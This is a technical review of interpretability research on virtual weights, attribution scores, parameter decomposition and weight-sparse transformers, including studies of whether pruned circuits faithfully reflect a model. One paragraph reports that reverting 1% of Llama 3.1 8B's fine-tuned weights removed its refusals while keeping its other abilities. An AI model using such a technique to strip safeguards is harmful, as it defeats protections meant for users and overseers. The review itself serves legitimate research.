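If most virtual weights are interference, one should be able to delete them and read the model's computation from the rest. Turner and colleagues deleted virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Virtual weights deleted | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 0.070 nats |

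The intact model's loss is 3.38 nats, so even the last row corresponds to only about a 7% rise in perplexity. Deleting weights by magnitude did far more damage at every level, except among the negative weights from features to logits. This exception may be because the formula underestimates the effect of weights that suppress a token, as in the example with the weight of −5.

Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly as many weights as the original model has, made the predictions much worse. The expanded model therefore depends on more than a small fraction of its hundreds of millions of connections, at least when described in terms of tokens and transcoder features.

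A random sample of 7,765 weights supports this. In the sample, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful on average. Many of the helpful and harmful effects were so close to zero that their sign may be due to the particular text used, but tens of percent of the weights were helpful by a statistically clear margin. The helpful effects totaled about 13 times the harmful ones.

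An estimated 2.43% of the 331 million virtual weights, or about 8 million, account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. Those 8 million are still almost three times as many weights as the original model has.

The 2.43% figure rests on only about 190 weights in the sample, and a few extremely helpful weights that the sample missed could change it. As a rough check, scaling the sample up to all the virtual weights gives a net helpfulness of about 5.7 nats, which is reassuringly not far from the 4.9 nats by which the model improves on guessing every token with equal probability. The two numbers don't have to match, because the effects of single deletions don't generally add up.

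For the same reason, keeping the most helpful 2.43% might not preserve 90% of the model's performance. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) accounts for joint effects by learning a ranking instead of scoring each part separately. The method repeatedly picks a random number of parts to keep, intervenes on the others, and adjusts the ranking to reduce the loss. In one application, the researchers ranked the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. Returning 1% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning stopped the model from refusing requests, while it kept its other abilities.

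### Scores based on features that are active together

Larger models can have millions of features, so testing every virtual weight by ablation takes too much computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which studied an 18-layer model and the commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, used scores that require less computation. Each score multiplies a virtual weight Vᵢⱼ, from feature i to feature j, by a measure of how often or how strongly the two features are active together.

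Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average contribution of feature i to feature j, counting only tokens on which j is active:

ERA = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢ where aⱼ > 0, otherwise 0]

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which feature j is strongly active:

TWERA = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

If a virtual weight of 5 connects two features that are never active together, ERA and TWERA are both 0. Suppose instead that a weight of 0.5 connects two features that are active together on 10% of tokens and inactive on the rest, with activations of 2 for the source and 3 for the target. ERA is 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1, and TWERA is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1. TWERA is higher because it divides by the target's average activation, 0.3, so the target's rarity doesn't lower the score.

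In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that leads the model to name a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Sorting by TWERA removed many of these but kept a feature for ultimate frisbee and another for naming games. They also checked 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens and found that, even among the largest one in a million positive virtual weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. The original paper reports this finding for the 18-layer model, although Turner and colleagues describe it as a result about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

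A connection that goes unused in 150 million tokens may still matter in rarer text, so this result only suggests interference. Some extremely small virtual weights also get high TWERA scores because their features are often active together, so the ranking may reflect correlation more than connection strength. And a negative weight strong enough to keep its target off whenever the source is active gets a score of 0, although deleting it could switch the target on, as with the ReLU unit's weight of −10.

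Ameisen and colleagues found raw virtual weights easier to interpret when they considered only features active on two-digit addition problems. Most connections then made sense in terms of the numbers involved. This restriction removes many pairs of features that are never active together, so fewer of the large weights are accidental.

In the one-layer model, ERA and effectiveness give similar results. Turner and colleagues consider effectiveness an improvement because it measures what reaches the output. But they doubt that a better score would allow much more pruning, because so many virtual weights are helpful.

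### Reading features from their weights

Inferring what a feature does from its weights is risky if large virtual weights can be accidental. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this kind of inference on GPT-2 small by trying to work out what features respond to without looking at the text that activates them. They used virtual weights and information about which features were active on the hidden text. For one feature, this evidence pointed to surnames, years and an opening bracket, so they guessed that it detects semicolons in lists of academic citations. The text confirmed the guess, so the large weights were informative in this case.

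Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used ablation to check this kind of reading in the larger models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. To score each token, they multiplied the weights with which each sparse autoencoder feature writes to the residual stream by the matrix that produces the logits. They called a feature "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-9B met this definition.

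They then ablated up to 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers (eight per model) and recorded how much the logit of each feature's top token changed. For comparison, they also ablated a feature that failed all three tests but was active at the same point in the text and had writing weights of similar overall size.

| Median effect of ablation, range over 16 layers | Semantic features | Comparison features |
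|---|---|---|
| Change in the top token's logit | 0.8 to 7.1 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Change in all predictions (KL divergence, nats) | 0.02 to 0.38 | 0.0001 to 0.005 |

The semantic feature had the larger effect on the logit in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer. This shows that a large virtual weight in a coherent group usually has a real effect when the feature is active. The first row is less surprising because the token was chosen to match the semantic feature rather than the comparison feature.

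The features in each pair may also differ in activation. Ablation removes the writing weights multiplied by the feature's activation, but Liu and Deng matched only the weights. They ran the test on the text that activates the semantic feature most strongly, where the comparison feature may be only weakly active. This could explain some of the difference in both rows. The experiment also tested whole features, so it doesn't show whether a feature's largest virtual weight matters more than its smaller ones.

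### Are features the right units?

The number of interference weights depends on which units one chooses to connect, and some researchers doubt that features from a separate network are the best units to use. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are the original neurons "in disguise", though some combine several neurons. For example, two features that respond to the word "red" could be reconstructed from the weights of four neurons.

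In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seemed to have several unrelated jobs. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

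These results concern what individual neurons represent. They don't remove the interference between "IN" and "utions", because that connection runs directly from one token to the other, without neurons or transcoder features. As long as 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions, their virtual weights can't all take independent values. But if neurons turn out to be better units of analysis than features, the count of helpful and harmful weights in the rest of the model could change.

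Turner and colleagues also suspect that their choice of units is the main obstacle to a simpler description. Suppose every token that ends a word raises the logits of all the tokens that can begin one. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, that takes a million virtual weights, all of them helpful. If "ends a word" and "begins a word" were themselves units, the same effect would need only one weight between them and 2,000 weights linking them to the tokens. The researchers' transcoder is also imperfect, and several of its features still respond to unrelated things.

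The model is easier to analyze than larger ones because it has a single layer and no normalization, so each path to the output has fixed virtual weights. With normalization, the effect of a connection would also depend on the size of everything else in the residual stream. With more layers, a virtual weight could affect the output through later features and attention heads, and other parts of the model could compensate if it were removed. The model was still improving when training stopped, so more training might have removed some of its interference.

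Researchers may do less work of this kind on larger models in the near future. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely towards research with nearer-term uses in safety.

Training also sets virtual weights only indirectly, through the model's 2.9 million original weights. Turner and colleagues can delete the connection from "IN" to "utions" in the expanded model, but no edit to the original weights does only that, because changing the numbers for either token would alter thousands of other virtual weights. The experiment is strong evidence that a large connection between two parts of a model can be useless or harmful, but it doesn't show that any large weight in the original matrices is dispensable. Each of those weights contributes to thousands of virtual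 weights, some helpful and some not.

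## Scoring parts of a weight matrix instead of single weights

Deleting one original weight changes many virtual weights at once, so some researchers conclude that a single weight is the wrong thing to score. They look instead for parts of a weight matrix that each do one job, even when several parts share the same entries.

A matrix with two inputs and two outputs shows why this could matter. Each inner bracket is a row holding the weights into one output:

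[[0, 8], [8, 0]] = [[4, 4], [4, 4]] + [[−4, 4], [4, −4]]

| Input | Full matrix | First part alone | Second part alone | Full matrix without its top-right weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (8, 8) | (8, 8) | (0, 0) | (0, 8) |
| (1, −1) | (−8, 8) | (0, 0) | (−8, 8) | (0, 8) |

The first part alone produces the output for inputs along (1, 1), and the second alone produces the output for inputs along (1, −1). Deleting the top-right weight of 8 disrupts both, and the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) then give the same output. The top-left weight is 4 in the first part and −4 in the second, so it is zero in the full matrix. Anyone scoring single weights would treat it as a missing connection, even though both parts use it.

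This split is better only for these inputs. If the matrix received only (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input would use one of the two 8s, and single weights would be the better units. A method for finding parts therefore has to use the data as well as the weights.

### Learning the parts

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). APD starts with a set of random parts, each as large as the whole network, and trains them with three loss terms. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. For the minimality loss, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output on a given input, runs the network with only the highest-scoring parts, and penalizes any difference from the original output. The simplicity loss penalizes the singular values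 of the parts in use, each raised to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, one singular value of 4 adds 2 to the loss and two singular values of 2 add 2.83, so the loss favours parts built from few directions.

They tested APD on toy networks where they had a good idea of the right answer. One network copied 5 features through 2 dimensions, as in the earlier example of superposition. APD found one part per feature, each pointing in almost exactly the right direction but about 11% too small. Ordinary matrix factorization could not have done this, because it finds at most two parts in a matrix of rank two. Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and APD found a part for each function. Removing half of the parts barely changed the output if the part for the active input was kept, but changed it a lot if that part was removed. Some parts also computed a little of a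 second function.

APD needs as much memory for each part as for the whole network, requires the user to guess how many parts an input needs, and relies on slopes, which saturation makes unreliable. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with a method, SPD, that addresses all three problems. Each SPD part is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row of numbers. It responds to a single direction in the input and writes a single direction to the output, like both parts in the example above.

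SPD also learns a causal importance g for each part on each input. This is a number from 0, meaning that one can remove the part without changing the output, to 1, meaning that one cannot. A small network predicts g, and the method tests the prediction by multiplying the part by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and the predicted importance of the first part is 0.6. The method then multiplies that part by something between 0.6 and 1, and the output lands anywhere from (4.8, 4.8) to (8, 8). The error pushes g up towards 1. The second part outputs zero whatever its multiplier, so a penalty on the sum of gᵖ, for some positive power p, pushes its importance down to 0.

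Because the random numbers differ from part to part, the output has to be preserved under many combinations of partial removals. Causal importance therefore differs from the effect of a single deletion. In the Space Invaders network, a second cut reversed the damage from cutting the loop on neuron 0. The loop would still count as important, because play is normal whenever it is intact. If either of two connections is enough to preserve the output, marking one of them as important satisfies the test, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The Shapley value would divide the credit equally.

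In the network with 5 features, Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the right directions and came within 1% of the right sizes. They also succeeded on networks where APD had failed, including one that spread 102 functions over three layers. For the network with 50 neurons, SPD's result partly contradicted APD's. APD had split the neurons' output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function, while SPD found 50 rank-one parts that were always active together, which amounts to one large part. The researchers think the earlier split came from a badly chosen setting, so a plausible decomposition can be wrong even in a toy network.

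### A language model in ten thousand parts

Random removals rarely find the worst combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary that adjusts the multipliers of the supposedly unimportant parts to make the output as wrong as possible. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

| Aim | APD | SPD | VPD |
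|---|---|---|---|
| Parts add up to the original weights | Squared difference | Squared difference | Squared difference, with the remainder kept as an extra part |
| Important parts reproduce the output | Run with the top-scoring parts only | Random partial removal of the rest, in all layers and in one layer at a time | Random and adversarial partial removal of the rest |
| Few parts per input | Number fixed in advance | Penalty on importance | Penalty on importance |
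| Simple parts | Penalty on singular values | Rank one | Rank one, with an extra penalty on parts that are important often |

The extra penalty is there because two unrelated computations can sometimes share one rank-one matrix, such as when one uses positive activations and the other uses negative ones.

They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrix that represents the tokens. VPD used 9,972 of the 38,912 available parts, and on average only 205 had any causal importance at a given position in the text. When they varied the number of available parts by a factor of eight, the number in use hardly changed, which suggests that it depends more on the model than on the settings.

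| What they ran | Loss | Share of training after which the original had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row looks worse when measured by training than by loss because a model makes most of its progress early in training. By either measure, about 2% of the parts reproduce much, but not all, of the model's behaviour at each position. Under the usual training objectives, VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same loss, but this advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both on matching objectives.

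### Does a part's size predict its importance?

None of these studies seems to compare size and causal importance systematically. In the toy networks, the parts that SPD left unused had shrunk to almost nothing, but this shows only that a weight of zero has no effect, not whether larger parts matter more among those in use.

The nearest thing to evidence comes from one attention layer of the language model. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with "keys" from earlier ones to decide where to attend. The largest query part and the largest key part in this layer were also the most often important, at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. Together they direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the largest query part greatly reduced this attention in several heads, while removing any other query part made no visible difference. Bushnaq and colleagues say the match between size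 and frequency may be a coincidence. Frequency also doesn't measure how much a part matters.

Another query part in the same layer shows that knowing a part's size and its input is not always enough to predict whether it matters. The researchers measure a part's activation as its size multiplied by how well the input matches the direction the part reads, much as Wanda multiplies a weight by the size of its input. This query part has a high activation on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs. However, it is usually important in "there is" or "it was" but not in "she is", because a query only affects attention if a matching key occurs earlier in the text.

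Comparing sizes across matrices would raise the rescaling problem again. Doubling all the query weights in a head and halving its key weights doubles the size of every query part but leaves every attention score unchanged. A fair test would rank the parts within each matrix by size and by the damage from removing them. This experiment is manageable with about 10,000 parts.

### Training a model with few weights

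Another response to tangled weights is to train a model with very few nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could return if its next update was large enough.

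Like gradual pruning, this method keeps weights based on their magnitude, but the model can adapt to that rule throughout training. Anything the model needs has to end up in a large weight. The method therefore makes magnitude a usable guide to which weights to keep, but doesn't test whether it already was one.

The researchers then looked for circuits, the smallest sets of units and connections that could do a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained a mask that removed as many units and channels as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, and they replaced each removed activation with its mean. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

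The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies the second signal to the end of the string. The circuit for a harder task, choosing between one and two closing brackets, averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would therefore dilute the average and cause errors. It did, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

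They tested the circuits by ablation. The loss on a circuit's task stayed low when they removed everything outside the circuit, but performance dropped severely when they removed only the circuit. They note that replacing activations with their means is an imperfect test of whether a circuit matches the model's own computation.

The sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

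Sparse training may also make single weights reasonable units again. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted weights one at a time and had a language model write a short rule for where each deletion changed the predictions. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the rise in loss, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao's model had a reliable rule, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. In one unit that detects numbers, different incoming weights mattered for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

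Even in the sparse models, deleting a single weight changed the loss by anywhere from less than 0.000001 to more than 0.001. Evidently, the magnitude rule can keep a weight that has little effect. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sorted the weights by this effect rather than by magnitude, so their results don't show whether the largest remaining weights had the largest effects.

### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

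Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on two-layer models trained on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. The sparse models all had smaller circuits than the ordinary one on two of three tasks, and two of the three sparse models did on the third. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but several checks suggested that the model was not using them.

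Drori tested pruning on a nonsense version of a pronoun task, where the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, instead of "he" or "she". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units and channels that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version needed only about 10, but a method that reveals only what a model computes should have found no circuit for the nonsense version.

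Other pruned circuits worked differently from the intact model. In the intact model, one attention head attended back to the name, while in the pruned model it attended equally to every token. The pruned model still got the right answer because the remaining channels carried almost no signal except on names. Some units also took on new roles, including one that distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

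The most telling check used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders. A circuit can predict the pronoun in these sentences either by matching the first name's gender, which is correct, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The original model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on choosing the opposite gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

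Some of this may come from Drori's choices. He replaced removed activations with zero because that gave smaller circuits. He later wrote that using means might have given more faithful circuits, but would take about 100 units and channels for the pronoun task. A commenter on the post, apparently from Gao's team, was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, since means usually had in the team's experiments. The commenter also called the evidence of changed roles very clear.

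Normalization also helped the pruned models by amplifying what was left, as it does when researchers ablate a single attention head. When Drori held the normalization factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in one model but worse in another, so normalization can't be the whole explanation. He thinks the pruning method is the problem and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

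### Putting the removed parts back

One of the developers of parameter decomposition replied that they had seen the same thing in their own work. With enough parts to choose from, removing the right ones can produce almost any result. Suppose four parts add 3, −3, 2 and −2 to a word's score. In the intact network these contributions cancel out, but removing the two negative parts leaves a "circuit" that raises the score by 5.

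They address this by letting an adversary restore any of the removed parts. In this example it would put back −3 and −2, and the preference would vanish. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on the sentence "The princess lost her crown", looking for the parts of their language model that predict "her" after "lost". They chose one set of parts without an adversary and another with one.

| Parts kept | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | With the rest removed by random amounts | With an adversary choosing the amounts |
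|---|---|---|---|
| 6, chosen without an adversary | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, chosen with an adversary | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, so the six parts appear to predict the word better than the whole model does. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb and raise the scores of pronouns. The six parts aren't an artifact of the pruning method, since removing one of them from the intact model changes its prediction to "his". However, the small set leaves out all the parts that raise the scores of other words and all the parts that counteract those increases, an omission that random removal did not reveal.

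The larger set describes the prediction more accurately but is much harder to understand, and the researchers did not try to explain all 150 parts. It is also incomplete, as the drop to 0.443 shows.

It isn't clear how strong the adversary should be. Against the full decomposition, 20 steps of adversarial adjustment gave a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's predictions, while 160 steps gave 25, at which point the predictions bore little resemblance to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. The developer's reason, given in a reply to Drori, is that an unrestricted adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise, so they make it choose one set of removals for a whole batch of text. Drori had proposed repeating the comparison between sparse and ordinary models with a pruning method that finds faithful circuits.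 Until someone does, the sixteenfold difference in circuit size may partly reflect how easily pruning finds a shortcut in each kind of model.
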